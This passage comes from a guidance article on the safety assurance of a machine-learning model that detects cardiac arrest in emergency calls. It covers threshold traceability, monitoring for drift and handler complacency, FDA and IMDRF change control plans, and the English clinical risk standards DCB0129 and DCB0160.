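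A gap can be a requirement that addresses no hazard, such as "the model classifies at least 97% of calls correctly". A model that never raised an alert would meet it. Some hazards also have no requirement. The table goes only as far as recognising a cardiac arrest, but in Copenhagen many callers got no CPR instructions even after the arrest was recognised, so the hazard of missing instructions needs its own rows.

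A reviewer should also check that each threshold has a reason by asking what would happen if the number were slightly worse. The team can justify the 91% because, if the model flagged only 90% of arrests, handlers would miss about 102 in every 1,000, which is over the limit. If nobody can justify a threshold this way, someone probably chose it because the model could already reach it. People have to judge whether the reasons make sense, though software can find empty cells in a traceability table.

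### Four changes that can break the allocation

| Change | Assumption that may fail | Monitoring that would show it | Requirements to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model | Handlers alone miss at most 60% of the arrests the model misses | Run both versions on the same recordings and list every arrest on which they differ | Detection, false alerts, overlap, and handlers' response to alerts |
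| Another service adopts the model | Handlers alone miss 25% of arrests, and four calls in 1,000 concern an arrest | Review local recordings and run the model silently before launch | All except the fault display, which needs only a check after installation |
| A guideline changes | Handlers ask the same questions as in the recordings | A named person compares each new guideline with the assumptions, and staff compare alert times before and after | Detection, timing, and any fixed rule based on the old practice |
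| Handlers get used to the tool | Handlers still assess every call themselves | Regular practice calls in which the model misses an arrest | Handlers' response to silence and to alerts, and the training |

The earlier formula shows how much each change could matter. All the numbers in these examples are invented.

#### A retrained model

Suppose a retrained model flags 93% of arrests instead of 91%, but handlers would have recognised all of the extra arrests anyway. The number missed falls only from 97 to 95 per 1,000. If the new model also raises more false alerts, and handlers start to ignore 25% of important alerts instead of 20%, they miss about 105 per 1,000. The service then fails its target even though the new model detects more arrests.

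#### A new site

At a service with less experienced staff, handlers might miss 35% of arrests unaided. If the other shares stayed the same, about 117 of every 1,000 arrests would go unnoticed with the model, compared with 350 without it. The service might reasonably accept a lower target, but it needs to know that it is doing so. If arrests were also half as common, only about one alert in five would be correct, so the test of how handlers respond to alerts would no longer apply.

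The limits agreed for a sepsis model at one hospital may not suit another hospital where nurses measure blood pressure less often or more patients have heart failure.

#### A revised guideline

Under a new guideline, call handlers might start CPR instructions after fewer questions. The model would then have less conversation to analyse before the handler acts, and more of its alerts would come too late to be useful. Its measured detection rate might fall even though patients were getting help sooner, so the team would have to check both the detection rate and how soon patients get help before deciding that anything was wrong.

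Some guideline changes don't show up in the data, so a check for data drift would not detect them. For example, when the latest sepsis guidelines lowered the blood pressure target for older patients, a model built around the old target would have kept giving the same advice to the same kinds of patients. Someone therefore has to compare new guidelines with the list of assumptions.

#### Staff who have got used to the tool

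The allocation assumes that the lack of an alert reassures handlers in a tenth of the calls where that reassurance could make them miss an arrest. If that share grew to half over two years, handlers would miss about 111 arrests per 1,000. The model's detection rate and the number of alerts would stay the same, so a manufacturer monitoring only the software would not detect the problem.

Practice calls are a better check of how well handlers do without the model than real calls taken while it is down, because the service can run as many as it needs. If the model is down for 2% of the year, a service with 2,000 arrests a year would have only 40 to examine. If handlers recognised 30 of those, the 95% confidence interval would be about 60% to 86%.

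#### How quickly monitoring can find a problem

Counting missed arrests is the most direct check, but it is slow. The same service has about 167 arrests a month, so a monthly recognition rate near 90% is uncertain by almost five percentage points either way. If the true rate fell to 87%, several months could pass before anyone was confident that it had fallen, and handlers would miss about five extra arrests a month during that time.

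*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that deterioration can be hard to identify and calls for ready-to-use fail-safes and contingency plans. The service should therefore decide before launch what result would lead it to raise the threshold, retrain staff or switch the model off, and who can make that decision at night.

### Agreeing on model updates in advance

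In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan does not have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact.

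FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance includes a hypothetical example that resembles the cardiac arrest model. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms and keep its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original version's. If it does, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users.

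Comparing each update with the original version prevents a gradual decline in performance. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the version before it, the fifth could be five points worse than the model the FDA reviewed.

The margin also has to fit the allocation. If the cardiac arrest model starts at 91%, it can lose only about 0.6 points before handlers miss more than 10% of arrests, so a margin of one point would be too wide. A manufacturer that chose the margin without seeing the service's calculation could follow its plan exactly and still cause the service to fail to meet its target.

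An invented plan for this model might allow yearly retraining on new calls if the new version meets all of these conditions:

- It flags at least 91% of arrests overall and 85% of those in Welsh-language calls.
- It flags at most 0.7% of other calls.
- Handlers alone miss at most 60% of the arrests it misses.
- In simulated calls, handlers still act on at least 80% of the important alerts.

The FDA's example has no equivalent of the last condition, because it tests only the software.

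IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international group of regulators, asks for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. The manufacturer also needs a way to block the release of any change that fails them. IMDRF recommends assessing changes together as well as one at a time. For example, a lower threshold and a redesigned alert might each pass alone but overload handlers when combined.

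A plan covers only the changes and test methods it specifies. In the intensive care example, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another FDA example, the plan allows a manufacturer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. That also requires a new submission. The restriction is sensible because changing the reference labels can make a model look better without improving it.

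Plans can also allow different changes at different sites. This could help a service whose callers have unusual accents, but each site would then have its own version of the model and need its own traceability table. IMDRF notes that some countries may not permit local changes and that some do not accept these plans at all. A British service could still write similar limits into its contract.

### What the manufacturer and the care provider need from each other

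In England, the manufacturer gives the provider its risk assessment and any transferred controls under DCB0129, and the provider acts on them under DCB0160. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a health organisation that wants to use a product should receive the manufacturer's documentation if it asks.

The provider needs the assumptions as well as the list of controls. Suppose the manufacturer's report asks the service to train its handlers and gives only one number, the 91% detection rate. It does not mention that the design depends on one alert in three being correct. After a patient dies in a missed arrest, a manager lowers the alert threshold, and the model now flags 94% of arrests. False alerts multiply, and handlers begin to ignore 40% of the important alerts instead of 20%. If the other assumptions hold, the number of missed arrests rises from 97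 to about 124 per 1,000, even though the model's detection rate has improved.

The provider also has to tell the manufacturer about changes, because the manufacturer cannot otherwise know that the service has replaced its telephone system, rewritten its script or hired 50 new handlers. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* asks the manufacturer and provider to agree on who monitors the model and who manages changes to it. If a manufacturer claims it can monitor safety without the provider's help, the provider should ask for clear evidence. The example of handlers who grow used to the tool is a good reason to doubt that claim.

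Templates can make the handover easier. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for hospitals that use its digital consent software, has a place for the controls from the supplier's hazard log that the hospital must carry out. But it also includes a ready-made statement that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. A hospital should keep that statement only if its own assessment supports it.

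### The review of the two English standards

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) consulted manufacturers and users from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Between January and July 2025, NHS England had held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory and identified gaps in what they cover, including AI governance and interactions between complex systems. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into use, when most of the assumptions in the table could fail.

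The groups considered current enforcement too weak. Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, makes a similar criticism in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026). He argues that the standards are sound but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement, and he wants clinical safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. This is one respondent's opinion, but a safety officer without time to read the assumptions can't notice when one fails.

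The legal duty may also become stricter. Health and care bodies currently have to "have regard to" the standards. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England has promised a report on the consultation with proposals for revising the standards, but had apparently not published it by early December 2026. Until revised standards specify what manufacturers of AI must disclose, a provider can require them, as a condition of purchase, to disclose the assumptions behind each threshold and give notice of any change to those assumptions.
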